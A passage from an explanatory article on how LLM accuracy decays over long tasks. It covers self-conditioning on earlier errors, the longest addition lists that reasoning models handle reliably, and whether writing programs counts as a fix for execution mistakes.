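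Larger models in both families stayed accurate for more steps, and the gains did not appear to shrink between 4 and 32 billion parameters. This supports plain scaling, but for an unexpected reason. The prompt contained all the necessary knowledge and even the small models could do the individual steps, so the larger ones must have been more reliable at them.

#### Repeating one's own mistakes

The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because it contained their earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' previous answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They checked whether the models correctly added the next number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

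At turn 100, models did worse when the history contained more errors. The team calls this self-conditioning and suggests that it comes from predicting likely text, since the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse as errors were added, although they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct.

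Qwen3 models with thinking on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The benefit may also come partly from the models' input, because the software removed their earlier thinking from the history, and ordinary models improved when the researchers deleted older turns. Gemma 3 models still repeated their mistakes when they reasoned step by step. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn did not solve the problem either, as some made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

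Self-conditioning can't reduce a model's chance of a perfect run, because a perfect run contains no earlier mistakes. It matters more when a model can recover from a mistake, such as when an agent searching a website can try again. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three tests of such agents and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates, since it is often unclear which step in a realistic task was wrong.

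#### How far thinking extends the task

In another experiment, the models received all the words at once and had to give the final total. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek V3 could handle no more than six words. R1, its reasoning counterpart, could handle more than 100. The team then searched for the longest list that each reasoning model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last two columns are not measurements but follow from the compounding formula:

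| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied errors per 10,000 steps | Implied length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 5 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 | 5 |

GPT-5 probably did better than most people could by hand, though the team did not test people. But a user who needs the total to be right 99% of the time could trust GPT-5 to add only about 98 numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about five. If accuracy declines through a list, as it did in the turn-by-turn task, the true limits would be higher.

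On this evidence, larger models and reasoning-focused training move the failures to longer tasks instead of removing them. Size helped a model keep going over more turns, and thinking greatly increased how much it could do in a single reply. A failure that appears only after a million additions doesn't matter for everyday purposes. The models of 2025 had reached that point for short sums, but not for every easy task, as o3's letter counts show.

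### Whether a tool counts as a fix

A simple program can add 2,000 numbers without a mistake. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, to write a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of listing the 32,767 moves. They almost always succeeded in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The puzzle is a standard programming exercise, so the models may have memorized the solution. Still, a model that can write the program has the right method available, even if it can't carry out the moves itself.

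Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. They compare this to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand although software could do it. This is a fair way to test what training has taught a model, and by that standard success with a tool is not evidence that larger models or reasoning-focused training worked. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants the right answer. Using a tool also doesn't imply that a model can't do the elementary steps, since people who can add still use calculators for long sums.

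Tools help only if the model uses them when it should. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* reports that Claude, after being asked how one would approach a sliding puzzle in general, wrote and ran a program that found the correct 15 moves. The article also reports that without that prompt, models commonly fail to apply methods they can describe when asked.

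A program can also carry out the wrong instructions without error. Coding agents did better than models without code on Zhang and colleagues' visual tasks, for example, but their programs often misread the images. Sinha and colleagues add that some steps are too vague to turn into a program, and that repeatedly choosing the right tool is itself a long task in which errors can compound.

Tools therefore help a lot with execution mistakes, such as losing track of a sum, but little with questions that contain a hidden condition, like the one about the car wash.
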